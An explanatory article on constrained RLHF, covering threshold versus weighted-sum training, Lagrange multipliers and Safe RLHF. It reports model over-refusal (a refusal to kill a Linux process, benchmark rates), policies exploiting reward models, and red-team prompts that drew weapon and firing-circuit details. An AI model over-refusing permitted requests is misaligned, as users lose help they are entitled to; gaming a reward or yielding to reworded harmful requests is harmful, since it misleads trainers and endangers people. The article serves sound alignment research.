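# Constrained training of language models to meet helpfulness and harmlessness thresholds together

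## What does it mean for a model to meet several thresholds at once?

Constrained training is a family of methods for fine-tuning a language model to reach set minimum levels, called thresholds, on several behaviours at once. The behaviours are usually helpfulness (doing what the user asks) and harmlessness (not producing dangerous or abusive content). A common alternative is to add the scores for each behaviour and train the model to maximise the total. Both approaches can produce the same model, but they use different criteria for which models are acceptable, and only the thresholds can be impossible for any model to meet.

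### Fine-tuning on human feedback

Both practices build on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which tunes a model on people's judgements of its answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described the method that later work started from. Contractors first wrote example answers, and the researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to imitate them. Labellers then ranked four to nine answers to the same prompt, and the researchers used these rankings to train a reward model, a second network that takes in a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the reward. The difference between the rewards for two responses estimates the log odds that a person would prefer the first to the second. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusted the language model towards answers with a high reward.

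The model under training is the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. A policy π gives, for every prompt x, a probability distribution π(y|x) over responses y. Since the reward model only approximates what people want, a policy that training pushes too hard towards a high score starts to exploit the errors in the approximation, for instance with long, confident answers that are no more useful than short ones. Trainers therefore subtract a charge, the KL penalty, for moving the policy's distribution away from that of a reference model, which is usually the policy as it stood before reinforcement learning began. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the objective in a form equivalent to this:

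maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here r is the reward, E the average over prompts and responses, and β a number the trainer picks. A larger β keeps the policy closer to its starting point.

A single reward has to cover everything the labellers care about, and their concerns can conflict. When a user asks for something harmful, for example, the most helpful answer is not the most harmless one. Ouyang and colleagues told labellers to prioritise helpfulness when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation.

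Pressure towards harmlessness can lead to over-refusal, which *OR-Bench* (2024), a benchmark for this problem, defines as refusing to give a helpful response when a safe and plausible one is possible. Lambert gives the example of an early chat model that refused to tell a user how to kill a Linux process, saying it could not help harm a living being. He adds that the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) contributed to such answers, as well as training.

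### Weights and thresholds

Let H be a policy's helpfulness and S its harmlessness, both as percentages. A weighted sum gives the policy a score of wH + (1 − w)S, for some weight w between 0 and 1. With equal weights, a policy at 99% helpfulness and 71% harmlessness scores the same as one at 85% on both, because its 14 extra points of helpfulness offset the 14 points it lacks in harmlessness. With thresholds of 80% on each, the first policy fails because its harmlessness is too low, and no gain in helpfulness alone can make it pass.

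A developer can combine weights and thresholds in one training problem. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, put weights on the behaviours that the developer is willing to trade against one another and thresholds, which they call minimum performance requirements, on the rest. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) defends the same arrangement using Herbert Simon's idea of satisficing, which holds that people commonly pursue one main goal and settle for good enough results on the others. The paper also argues that good weights are hard to choose when the objectives conflict.

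*ProSocialAlign* (2025) makes the stronger claim that a weighted sum recovers only the convex part of the trade-off curve between behaviours, which would put some acceptable models out of reach whatever the weights. This is true for a restricted family of models whose curve bends inward somewhere, but not if the developer may choose among all probability distributions over responses. Picking at random between two policies can yield any pair of averages on the line between theirs, which fills in the bend, and every point on the resulting curve is then best, or tied for best, under some weight. The main problem with weights is that nobody knows in advance which weight will produce the level they want.

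Scores can also be multiplied instead of added. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score, each between 0 and 1. A flagrantly unsafe answer therefore gets a reward of 0, however helpful it is. In less extreme cases, a higher score on one measure can still make up for a lower score on the other. For example, an answer with helpfulness of 1 and safety of 0.6 gets the same reward as one with helpfulness of 0.6 and safety of 1.

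The feasible set contains every policy, within some stated class, that satisfies all the thresholds. For helpfulness and harmlessness, these are the policies π with helpfulness H(π) ≥ a and harmlessness S(π) ≥ b, where a and b are the two thresholds. The thresholds are feasible if the set has at least one member and infeasible otherwise.

### A model with one adjustable number

As a toy example, suppose a model can only answer a request in full or refuse it, and bases that choice only on a suspicion score. The score follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1), for benign requests and N(2,1) for harmful ones. The model refuses whenever the score is above a cutoff t.

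Helpfulness is the share of benign requests that the model answers, which is Φ(t), the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the cutoff t. Harmlessness is the share of harmful requests that it refuses, which is Φ(2 − t). Raising the cutoff increases helpfulness and reduces harmlessness. The table gives both for a few cutoffs. Its last column is for a model whose suspicion score separates the requests better, with harmful requests following N(3,1).

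| Cutoff t | Helpfulness | Harmlessness, means 2 apart | Harmlessness, means 3 apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 97.7% | 99.9% |
| 0.7 | 75.8% | 90.3% | 98.9% |
| 1.0 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 97.7% |
| 1.3 | 90.3% | 75.8% | 95.5% |
| 1.5 | 93.3% | 69.1% | 93.3% |
| 1.7 | 95.5% | 61.8% | 90.3% |

If the means are 2 apart and both thresholds are 80%, helpfulness requires a cutoff t of at least 0.84 and harmlessness requires one of at most 1.16, so any cutoff from 0.84 to 1.16 meets both. If both thresholds are 90%, the cutoff would have to be at least 1.28 and at most 0.72, which is impossible. The highest threshold that both can meet is 84.1%, at t = 1. If the means are 3 apart, this maximum rises to 93.3%, at t = 1.5, and any cutoff from 1.28 to 1.72 meets both 90% thresholds.

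The developer of the weaker model could instead maximise wΦ(t) + (1 − w)Φ(2 − t), where w is the weight on helpfulness. Setting the derivative to zero gives a best cutoff of t = 1 + ½ ln(w/(1 − w)). Equal weights give t = 1, which meets the 80% threshold for both helpfulness and harmlessness. A weight of 0.8 on helpfulness gives t = 1.69, with helpfulness at 95.5% and harmlessness at only 62.1%. This cutoff misses the harmlessness threshold but maximises the weighted total, which is 88.8%, compared with 84.1% at t = 1. Only weights from about 0.42 to 0.58 meet both 80% thresholds. If both thresholds are 90%, no weight meets them, but the calculation still returns a best cutoff for each weight, without indicating that the requirement is out of reach.

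### Feasible for which models, prompts and measurements

The 90% thresholds became feasible when the suspicion score improved, although the thresholds stayed the same. Feasibility depends on the class of policies being considered, so that class needs to be stated. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) define the feasible set within the family of policies that a network can represent by varying its parameters. Li and colleagues distinguish such a family from the space of all stochastic policies, which contains every possible assignment of probabilities to responses. Thresholds may be feasible in the larger space but infeasible for a particular network. Li and colleagues' convergence proof also assumes strict feasibility, meaning that some policy clears every threshold with a margin. In the toy example, 80% and 80% is strictly feasible, while thresholds set exactly at the best equal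 pair leave only one acceptable cutoff and no margin.

Whether a model can meet both thresholds depends as much on the kinds of response it is permitted to give as on the network. Yuan and colleagues explain that older safety training, which teaches a model either to comply fully or to refuse, works badly for dual-use requests, where a general answer is harmless and a detailed one is not. OpenAI's o3 model, which had this training, gave full firing-circuit details for a pyrotechnic charge when the request read like an engineering exercise, but refused the same information when the wording was more suspicious. For GPT-5, the team added a third kind of response, high-level guidance without operational detail. They also compared two otherwise matched models, one with the older training and one with the new, on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic. The model with the new training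 was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on the others. The two models also differed in their reward, so the experiment does not show that the third option alone caused the gain. Still, a model that can answer in part may be able to meet a pair of thresholds that no comply-or-refuse policy can.

Percentages like those in the table also depend on the mix of prompts. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) audited 21 open-weight models on four sets of prompts. Llama-3-8B refused 2.80%, 4.22%, 11.12% and 17.08% of the benign prompts in the four sets, so it would meet a 10% ceiling on over-refusal on only two of them.

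Whether a model meets a threshold can also depend on which judge scores its responses. Al Hasan and Biswas had two language models, both also among the 21 under audit, judge every response. Across models and benchmarks, the two judges' results had a correlation of 0.990 for over-refusal but only 0.356 for harmful compliance, meaning unsafe answers to toxic prompts. One judge put the harmful compliance of Llama-3.1-8B at 0.11% and the other at 1.12%, so the model would meet a ceiling of 0.5% under the first judge but not the second. One author reviewed 50 of the disagreements and reported siding with the first judge in 47 cases and with the second in 41. If the judges gave conflicting labels in all 50, those counts cannot both be right, and the check does not show which judge to trust.

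Training usually uses a reward model's score in place of a judge's verdict, and the two can disagree. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* proposes a harmlessness threshold of −12 on a score that runs from −36 to 0, because GPT-4 judged over 90% of the responses at or above that value to be harmless. A policy whose responses all score −12 or higher would satisfy the threshold but could still produce some responses that GPT-4 judges harmful.

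### The model that refuses everything

Most tests define harmlessness as the absence of harmful output, so a model can meet any harmlessness threshold, taken alone, by refusing every request, at least if the test scores refusals correctly. In the toy example, lowering the cutoff without limit takes harmlessness to 100% and helpfulness to zero. In the audit, Al Hasan and Biswas count refusals as safe output, so a model that declined every request would have a harmful-compliance rate of 0%, and the problem would appear only in its over-refusal rate of 100%. Dai and colleagues note that in their own problem, too, a model that refuses to answer can count as safe while being of no help.

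A model that refuses often can still be unsafe, though. On the *OR-Bench* prompts, Airavata-7B refused 40.70% of the benign requests and still gave unsafe answers to 11.70% of the toxic ones, while Qwen-2.5-7B kept both rates under 1%. Across the 21 models the two rates were almost uncorrelated, and Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that the failures "do not trade off in any predictable way". This is well supported as a comparison between models, but it is weak evidence about any single model. Models differ in how well they tell toxic requests from benign ones, and a model whose ability to do so is fixed may still have to give up some helpfulness to become more harmless, or the reverse.

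Merging the two rates into one figure does not help either. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) does this with an F1 score, the harmonic mean of the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and the share of its refusals that are correct. In the toy example with equal numbers of benign and harmful requests, the cutoff t = 0.7 scores 0.842 and t = 1 scores 0.841. The slightly higher score therefore goes to the cutoff that answers only 75.8% of benign requests and fails an 80% threshold. A model that refuses every request still scores 0.667.

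A test of joint feasibility needs a threshold on helpfulness too, and some methods include one. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) requires the policy to close 70% of the gap in helpfulness between a reference policy and one that always picks the most helpful candidate response. This rules out a policy that achieves harmlessness by giving unhelpful answers, but the threshold depends on the available candidates, and the paper states that it is not an externally calibrated floor. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) addresses a different task, deciding when to call a software tool, and requires the probability of the correct behaviour to reach a minimum and the probability of each wrong behaviour to stay below a ceiling.

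Safe RLHF constrains only harm and maximises helpfulness subject to that constraint, which it enforces through an adjustable weight called a Lagrange multiplier. Comparing the highest helpfulness it reaches with a stated minimum can still show whether a model can meet both thresholds. In the toy example with the means 2 apart, a harmlessness threshold of 80% allows helpfulness of up to 87.7%, so thresholds of 80% and 80% are feasible together. A harmlessness threshold of 90% allows helpfulness of at most 76.4%, so thresholds of 90% and 90% are not. The second conclusion relies on 76.4% being the true maximum. For a real language model, a training run gives only the best value it found, and proving that no better value exists takes a separate argument.

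## How does a Lagrange multiplier turn a threshold into a training signal?

Reinforcement learning maximises a single number, but a threshold is a condition that a policy either meets or misses. Lagrange multipliers let a trainer handle thresholds with the same algorithms by adding a term to the reward for each threshold. The weight on that term is the multiplier, which rises while the policy misses the threshold and falls while the policy exceeds it.

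### The constrained problem and its Lagrangian

Let v₀(π) be the average score that the developer wants to maximise, such as helpfulness, and let v₁(π) to vₘ(π) be the averages that have thresholds θ₁ to θₘ. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, write the problem as:

maximise v₀(π) subject to vᵢ(π) ≥ θᵢ for i = 1, …, m

A ceiling, such as a maximum on harm, only reverses the inequality.

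Mathematicians call this setting a constrained Markov decision process, and Eitan Altman's 1999 book of that name is the standard reference. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, probabilities for the state that follows each action, and one reward to maximise. The constrained version adds other rewards whose averages must meet thresholds. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token (a word or part of a word). Each action appends its token to the text, so the next state is certain.

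The Lagrangian folds the thresholds into the objective, with one multiplier λᵢ ≥ 0 for each:

L(π, λ) = v₀(π) + Σ λᵢ (vᵢ(π) − θᵢ)

If a policy π meets every threshold, the lowest value of L over all choices of multipliers is v₀(π), which L reaches when every multiplier is zero. If the policy misses a threshold, L falls without limit as that threshold's multiplier grows. A policy that maximises this lowest value therefore solves the constrained problem. The problem can be seen as a game in which one player picks the policy to raise L and an opponent picks the multipliers to lower it.

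### One cycle of primal-dual training

Primal-dual training plays this game in small steps. One cycle goes as follows.

1. The trainer samples a batch of prompts, and the current policy generates a response to each.
2. The reward models score every response, giving r₀ for the main objective and r₁ to rₘ for the constrained behaviours.
3. With the multipliers held fixed, the trainer adjusts the policy to raise the mixed reward r₀ + Σ λᵢrᵢ, usually with a KL penalty as well. The thresholds play no part in this step because they are constants.
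4. The trainer averages each rᵢ over the batch to estimate vᵢ, and subtracts the result from θᵢ to get the violation.
5. Each multiplier changes to max(0, λᵢ + η(θᵢ − vᵢ)), where η is a step size.

The last step moves each multiplier in the direction that lowers L, because the derivative of L with respect to λᵢ is vᵢ − θᵢ. Without the floor at zero, the harmlessness multiplier could become negative if the model exceeded that threshold for long enough, and training would then reward harmful answers. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang, Li et al., 2024) points out that one earlier method left out the floor and so may not solve the original problem.

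The same cycle works for other behaviours. *Constraint-Rectified Training for Efficient Chain-of-Thought* (2026) uses a version of it to shorten a model's written reasoning while keeping its accuracy within a tolerance ε of a reference model's. Both models answer each batch of questions, so the algorithm re-estimates the threshold (the reference model's accuracy minus ε) at every step.

In the toy example with the means 2 apart, suppose the developer maximises helpfulness subject to a harmlessness threshold of 90%. With a weight of 1 on helpfulness and λ on harmlessness, the earlier formula for weighted sums gives the best cutoff as t = 1 − ½ ln λ. The table starts from λ = 1 and uses a step size of 10, with the shortfall measured as a fraction.

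| Round | Multiplier λ | Best cutoff t | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 5.9 points |
| 2 | 1.59 | 0.77 | 77.9% | 89.1% | 0.9 points |
| 3 | 1.68 | 0.74 | 77.1% | 89.6% | 0.4 points |
| 4 | 1.72 | 0.73 | 76.7% | 89.8% | 0.2 points |
| Limit | 1.76 | 0.72 | 76.4% | 90.0% | 0 |

Every round falls slightly short, so a run that stops early returns a policy that misses the threshold, if only by a little.

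The table also assumes that the policy reaches its best response to the multiplier in each round. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) use such a method in *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning*, training the language model again for each new set of multipliers. Most primal-dual methods take only one or a few gradient steps before the multipliers change again. This takes much less compute, but the policy lags behind the multipliers and the two can oscillate. Li and colleagues try to prevent this oscillation with predictive updates to both.

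Some ordinary RLHF already uses a multiplier of this kind. In Moskovitz and colleagues' baseline, the coefficient on the KL penalty rises when the policy's divergence from the reference model exceeds a set limit, and falls otherwise.

### The multiplier as a price

The limiting value of 1.76 is the number of points of helpfulness lost per point of harmlessness gained when harmlessness is exactly 90%. Raising the cutoff by a small amount dt adds φ(t)dt to helpfulness and takes φ(2 − t)dt from harmlessness, where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution. Along the frontier, helpfulness therefore falls by φ(t)/φ(2 − t) points per point of harmlessness gained, which simplifies to e^(2 − 2t). Harmlessness reaches 90% at t = 0.718, where this rate is e^0.563, or about 1.76.

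The multiplier has to equal this slope. The derivative of the Lagrangian, φ(t) − λφ(2 − t), is zero at the best cutoff, so λ = φ(t)/φ(2 − t). If λ were lower than the slope, raising the cutoff would add more helpfulness than it removed in weighted harmlessness, so training would raise the cutoff and harmlessness would fall below its threshold.

The multiplier gives the helpfulness lost per point of threshold only for small changes. Tightening the threshold from 90% to 91% lowers helpfulness by 1.86 points, which is more than the multiplier at 90%, because the frontier gets steeper along the way. The multiplier is 0.73 at a threshold of 80%, 3.6 at 95% and 14.2 at 99%, where the best achievable helpfulness is down to 37.2%. If training has converged, a developer can infer from a large multiplier that loosening the threshold slightly would raise helpfulness a lot.

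Before convergence, the multiplier is mostly a record of past violations. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows that a multiplier that starts at zero and is never clipped at zero equals the accumulated shortfall times the step size. In the table, the multiplier equals its starting value of 1 plus ten times the sum of the shortfalls. Its value of 1.59 in round 2 therefore doesn't estimate how much raising the harmlessness threshold from 90% would worsen the training objective.

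Some thresholds do not reduce helpfulness. Suppose the developer adds a test set of more blatant harmful requests, with suspicion scores following N(4,1), and requires the model to refuse 90% of these too. At t = 0.718 the model already refuses 99.9% of them. Loosening this threshold would not improve helpfulness, so its multiplier is zero. The general rule, complementary slackness, is that λᵢ(vᵢ − θᵢ) = 0 for every constraint at the optimum, so either the policy meets the threshold exactly or the multiplier is zero. In training, a multiplier shrinks to zero if the policy stays above the threshold, and it grows again if the policy falls below.

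### The duality gap

The dual function d(λ) is the highest value of the Lagrangian that any policy can reach with multipliers λ. It is never below the best value of the constrained problem, because a policy that meets all the thresholds has a Lagrangian of at least v₀. In the toy example, λ = 1 gives an upper bound of 78.3%, which proves that no cutoff combines 90% harmlessness with 80% helpfulness. Training a language model does not provide such a proof, because the training run may miss the true maximum of the Lagrangian.

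The dual problem is to find the multipliers that give the lowest bound. The duality gap is the difference between that bound and the best achievable value. The toy example has no gap, since λ = 1.76 gives a bound of 76.4%, which the model attains.

A gap can appear when only a few policies are available. Suppose a developer has three finished models. Model A has 90% helpfulness and 60% harmlessness, model B has 65% and 80%, and model C has 50% and 100%. With a harmlessness threshold of 80%, the best choice is B, at 65% helpfulness. The lowest bound is 70%, at λ = 1, so the gap is 5 points. B does not have the highest Lagrangian at any λ, because A's is highest when λ is below 1, C's is highest when λ is above 1, and A and C tie above B when λ is 1.

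The gap closes if the developer can send each request to A or C at random, with equal probability. Average helpfulness is then 70% and average harmlessness 80%, which equals the bound and beats B.

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) prove in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that the gap also closes whenever one optimises over all possible policies. The best achievable v₀ is a concave function of the thresholds, because random mixing fills in any inward bend, just as it does in the trade-off curve. At every interior point, a concave function has a straight line touching it from above, and the slope of that line gives the multipliers that close the gap. The proof assumes bounded rewards and strict feasibility (Slater's condition), which means that some policy clears every threshold with a margin. Without such a policy, the frontier can be vertical at the threshold,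 and then no finite multiplier matches its slope.

For single responses, we can mix two policies by flipping a coin to choose which one responds. When decisions unfold over many steps, averaging two policies' action probabilities in each state does not generally average their rewards. The proof therefore uses occupation measures, which give the (discounted) share of time a policy spends on each combination of state and action. Average rewards are linear in these shares, and any mixture of two occupation measures is the occupation measure of some policy.

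A real network cannot represent every policy, so the result carries over only approximately. Zhang and colleagues bound the gap for a language model's own parameters by (M + β + M‖λ‖₁)ν. Here M is the largest absolute score, β is the strength of the KL penalty, ‖λ‖₁ is the sum of the multipliers for slightly stricter thresholds, and ν measures how badly the network can fail to imitate an arbitrary distribution. The bound is small if ν is tiny, but ν is very hard to measure for a real network. The bound also loosens as the thresholds become harder to meet, because the multipliers grow.

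The theorem also requires fixed transition probabilities. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example with a positive duality gap, where the policy must meet its threshold under the worst transition probabilities in a range. The gap is zero when the range shrinks to a single value. A language model writing a single reply has no such uncertainty.

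### Is a constrained optimum only a weighted sum?

If the multipliers settle at λ*, the final policy maximises v₀ + Σ λᵢ*vᵢ. A sceptic can object that constrained training is just a compute-intensive way to choose weights, because a developer who knew λ* could fix the weights at those values and run ordinary RLHF.

The objection is correct for the usual formulation of constrained RLHF, which has a KL penalty and optimises over all response distributions. Averages are linear in the distribution and the KL penalty is strictly convex, so two different policies can't both be optimal. A mixture of the two would have the same average reward and a smaller penalty, so it would score higher than either. Zhang and colleagues show that under strict feasibility the single policy that maximises the Lagrangian at λ* is the constrained optimum. Huang and colleagues use this equivalence to reduce constrained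 alignment to one ordinary training run, and *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) uses it to reduce the Safe RLHF problem to a search over one number. Both rely on a formula for the dual function that avoids training a model for each candidate λ.

Without such a penalty, knowing the optimal multiplier λ* may not help. Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, calls the belief that it must help the scalarization fallacy. One of his examples has a single state and two actions, with x the probability of the first action. The goal is to minimise x subject to x ≥ ½, so the Lagrangian to minimise is x + λ(½ − x). At λ* = 1, the Lagrangian equals ½ for every x, so the correct policy, x = ½, ties with every other policy, including x = 0, which breaks the constraint.

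Such ties are unavoidable when only a randomising policy solves the constrained problem. Maximising a weighted sum of rewards is an ordinary Markov decision problem, which always has an optimal policy that never randomises. Under the optimal weights, that policy scores as well as the randomising one, even though it does not solve the constrained problem. In the example above, at λ = 1, model A alone ties with the fifty-fifty mixture of A and C, although A is only 60% harmless.

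Calvo-Fullana and colleagues give an example in which an agent moves between two outer regions by crossing a middle one. It must spend at least a third of its time in each outer region and as much as possible in the middle. Choosing between the available moves with equal probability solves the problem exactly. Suppose the agent instead maximises a weighted sum of the time it spends in each region, with a weight of 1 on the middle. If both outer weights are below 1, it spends half its time in the middle, which leaves too little for the outer regions. If one outer weight is above 1 and above the other, the agent stays in that region for good. If both are exactly 1, all policies score the same. Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021) similarly conclude in *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* that a fixed reward function cannot express a broader class of problems, which includes constrained ones.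 This result does not apply to a KL-regularised objective, because its penalty depends on the policy's own probabilities and so is not a fixed reward.

Szepesvári compares the situation to rock-paper-scissors. Every strategy has the same expected winnings against an opponent who plays each move a third of the time, but only the uniform strategy still does as well if the opponent adapts. Similarly, the constrained optimum is the policy that loses nothing when the multipliers can change, and continuing to update the multipliers penalises the other policies. Even with these updates, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues guarantee only that the thresholds hold on average over the whole run, so the policy at any one moment may violate them.

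Moskovitz and colleagues repeat Szepesvári's warning for language models, as a reason to keep adjusting the weights during training. The warning applies less strongly there because a KL penalty removes exact ties, but near-ties remain if the penalty is weak. Suppose a policy can answer like model A or model C, and the reference model does each half the time. The best policy then chooses C with probability 1/(1 + e^(−0.4(λ − 1)/β)), and λ = 1 gives exactly 80% harmlessness. If the developer sets λ to 0.9 by mistake, harmlessness is 79.0% when β is 0.4, but only 60.7% when β is 0.01. Huang and colleagues' expansion of the dual function shows the same dependence on β in general, with a small error in the multiplier changing the constrained score in proportion to 1/β. With a weak penalty, fixed weights are equivalent to a threshold only if the developer knows them very precisely.

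### Stating a threshold instead of a weight

Even where the two forms are equivalent, the developer has to supply different information for each. Paternain and colleagues note that weights and thresholds trace the same frontier, but the relation between them is not simple, and thresholds are often much easier to specify. *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning* (2025) makes the same case for deep learning generally, and describes the Lagrangian approach as the constrained method closest to a fixed penalty, except that its coefficients adapt during training.

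In the toy example, a weight that suits one model does not suit the other. For the model whose means are 3 apart, a 90% harmlessness threshold has a multiplier of 0.52 and allows 95.7% helpfulness. A developer who kept the weaker model's weight of 1.76 would get 95.4% harmlessness but only 90.5% helpfulness, giving up 5.2 points of helpfulness for harmlessness beyond the threshold. Using a weight of 0.52 on the weaker model would yield 74.9% harmlessness, far below the threshold. Primal-dual training with the threshold at 90% would find the right weight for each model.

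This advantage depends on having a reason for the threshold. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) applies the method to steering vectors, which developers add to a model's internal activations to change its behaviour. These vectors can also make the model less safe, so the training restores safety while limiting false refusals and the loss of the intended steering effect. Developers set only the tolerances for these two constraints beforehand, and the multipliers adapt automatically. But the researchers still had to tune the tolerance on the steering effect by trial and error, choosing the smallest value that let safety return close to its original level, although this number had a direct meaning for the model's behaviour.

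## What did Safe RLHF constrain, and what did it achieve?

Safe RLHF maximises helpfulness subject to a limit on average harm. Dai and colleagues, at Peking University, released it in October 2023 and believed it was the first method to combine constrained reinforcement learning with RLHF. They started from their own reproduction of Alpaca-7B, a version of Meta's LLaMA-7B fine-tuned on 52,000 example instructions. This model suited the purpose because it gave both harmful and harmless answers to the same prompts. Three rounds of data collection and training produced the models Beaver-v1, Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3.

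### Separate labels for helpfulness and harm

In Safe RLHF, labellers judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. If they gave a single overall preference, they would have to trade one against the other whenever a request is harmful.

Annotators first checked each question and answer against 14 categories of harm, including hate speech, privacy violation, terrorism, self-harm and child abuse. They labeled the answer safe only if it posed no risk in any category. They then ranked pairs of answers to the same prompt separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The safety labels make a threshold possible, because a ranking shows which answer is worse but not whether either is acceptable.

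Annotators agreed with each other on 69.00% of helpfulness judgements and 66.53% of safety judgements, compared with 61.65% when they gave a single overall preference. Random guesses between two answers would agree half the time, so even the separate labels are noisy. When the researchers inspected a 10% sample of the work, they approved at least 90% of the separate judgements but fewer than 80% of the overall preferences.

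Each round yielded a little over 30,000 pairs of answers from the latest model. In the first round both answers were unsafe in 44% of pairs, and by the third round in only 6%. Some of that fall may be because the third round had many more safety-related prompts that the model already handled well. To keep finding failures, the researchers attacked the model themselves, adding 464 attack prompts in the second round and 636 in the third. In one successful attack, Beaver-v1 declined to name the ideal murder weapon but then described suitable weapons.

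Annotation and quality control took about three weeks per round, while training took 10 to 20 hours. The labels cost about $70,000 in total and the training equipment about $120,000.

### A cost model whose zero means something

The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model R. The harmlessness data train a cost model C, which gives more harmful answers a higher score. In each pair, let y_w be the more harmful answer and y_l the less harmful one, and let s be +1 for an answer that the annotator labelled unsafe and −1 for one labelled safe. Leaving out a small regularisation term, the cost model minimises the average of:

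−log σ(C(y_w) − C(y_l)) − log σ(s_w · C(y_w)) − log σ(s_l · C(y_l))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. The first term is the usual ranking loss, which pushes the more harmful answer's cost above the other's. The other two terms push the costs of unsafe answers above zero and the costs of safe answers below zero.

The ranking term depends only on the difference between two costs, so it can't set the zero point that separates safe answers from unsafe ones. If two unsafe answers have costs of 3 and 1, their ranking loss is 0.13. Lowering both costs by 4, to −1 and −3, would make both answers appear safe without changing that loss. But the classification terms would rise from a total of 0.36 to 4.36, so training would move the costs back up.

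Dai and colleagues describe zero as the cost of an imaginary answer on the boundary between safe and unsafe. Under this reading, σ(C) is the probability that an answer with cost C is more harmful than the imaginary one. A cost of −3 means a 95% chance that the answer is safe, if the model's probabilities are accurate.

Two further experiments support the combined loss. In one, a model trained on the first round's rankings without the classification terms correctly predicted 69.5% of preferences but only 55.4% of safety labels, and no cutoff separated safe answers from unsafe ones. In the other, the researchers used a safety classifier's raw output as the cost, without rankings, and the resulting language model's harmlessness improved much less than with Safe RLHF.

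The table gives the accuracy of the models from each round on held-out data. The last column is for unified models, which the researchers trained on data from all three rounds and used for quick evaluations.

| Test accuracy | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Unified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, ranking | 78.13% | 75.73% | 77.32% | 73.95% |
| Cost model, ranking | 74.47% | 76.07% | 74.17% | 70.44% |
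| Cost model, safe or unsafe | 95.62% | 84.54% | 85.88% | 85.83% |

Classification accuracy fell after the first round, perhaps because blatantly harmful answers became rarer, leaving harder cases. In the last two rounds, the cost model gave roughly one in seven test answers a score with the wrong sign, according to the annotators' labels.

### From every response to the average response

Dai and colleagues first state the goal as a limit on every response:

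maximise E[R(y, x)] subject to C(y, x) ≤ 0 for every prompt x and response y

They considered this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning and replaced it with an expected-cost constraint:

maximise E[R(y, x)] subject to E[C(y, x)] + d ≤ 0

The average cost must therefore be at most −d. The trainer chooses the offset d, and a larger d requires a lower average cost. The stated purpose of d is to control the probability of harmful responses, but it does so only indirectly, because very safe responses can balance out harmful ones in the average.

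With d = 0, for example, a model meets the constraint if half its responses have a cost of +5 and half have a cost of −5, even though half its output is unsafe. The first round used this setting. The second and third used a stricter one, d = 3, which requires an average cost of −3 or lower. A model can still meet it with one unsafe response at +15 for every nine at −5.

### The training loop

Safe RLHF follows the primal-dual cycle and uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far the policy can move in a single update, for the policy's step. The trainer combines a loss for reward and a loss for cost as (L_R − λL_C)/(1 + λ). Apart from PPO's limits on each step, this update raises:

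(R − λC)/(1 + λ) − β · KL

When λ is 1, reward and cost each have a weight of one half. When λ is 4, reward has a weight of one fifth and cost four fifths. Dividing by 1 + λ keeps a large λ from making the policy's updates very large.

The KL penalty keeps the same strength β at every λ because the algorithm both subtracts it from the reward and adds it to the cost. Multiplying the expression by 1 + λ gives R − λC − (1 + λ)β · KL, so the penalty for leaving the reference model grows with λ relative to the helpfulness reward. A run that settles at some λ therefore solves the constrained problem with a KL coefficient of (1 + λ)β, and a stricter safety threshold also keeps the model closer to its starting point. Dai and colleagues used half of β in each place in the 2023 version of the paper and the full β in the conference version.

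The policy also had to keep imitating the Alpaca training examples, through a separate loss that the division by 1 + λ leaves untouched.

After the policy's update, the multiplier changes according to:

ln λₖ₊₁ = ln λₖ + α · λₖ · J_C

Here α is a step size and J_C is the average cost plus d. The algorithm estimates J_C with a moving average of recent costs. A positive J_C means that the policy is violating the constraint. Because the update applies to the logarithm of λ, λ stays positive without clipping.

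Under this update, the multiplier also changes faster when it is larger. With α = 0.04 and the average cost 2 above the threshold, one step raises a multiplier of 0.1 to only 0.101, a multiplier of 1 to 1.08, and a multiplier of 4 to 5.51. The penalty could therefore be slow to return after a long stretch of safe behaviour, and it grows faster and faster during a lasting violation. Neither the update rule nor the published list of settings includes an upper limit on λ.

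The main settings changed between rounds:

| Setting | Beaver-v1 | Beaver-v2 | Beaver-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold on average cost (−d) | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Starting multiplier | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Multiplier step size α | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| KL coefficient β | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Weight on imitating Alpaca data | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Passes over the prompts | 3 | 3 | 4 |

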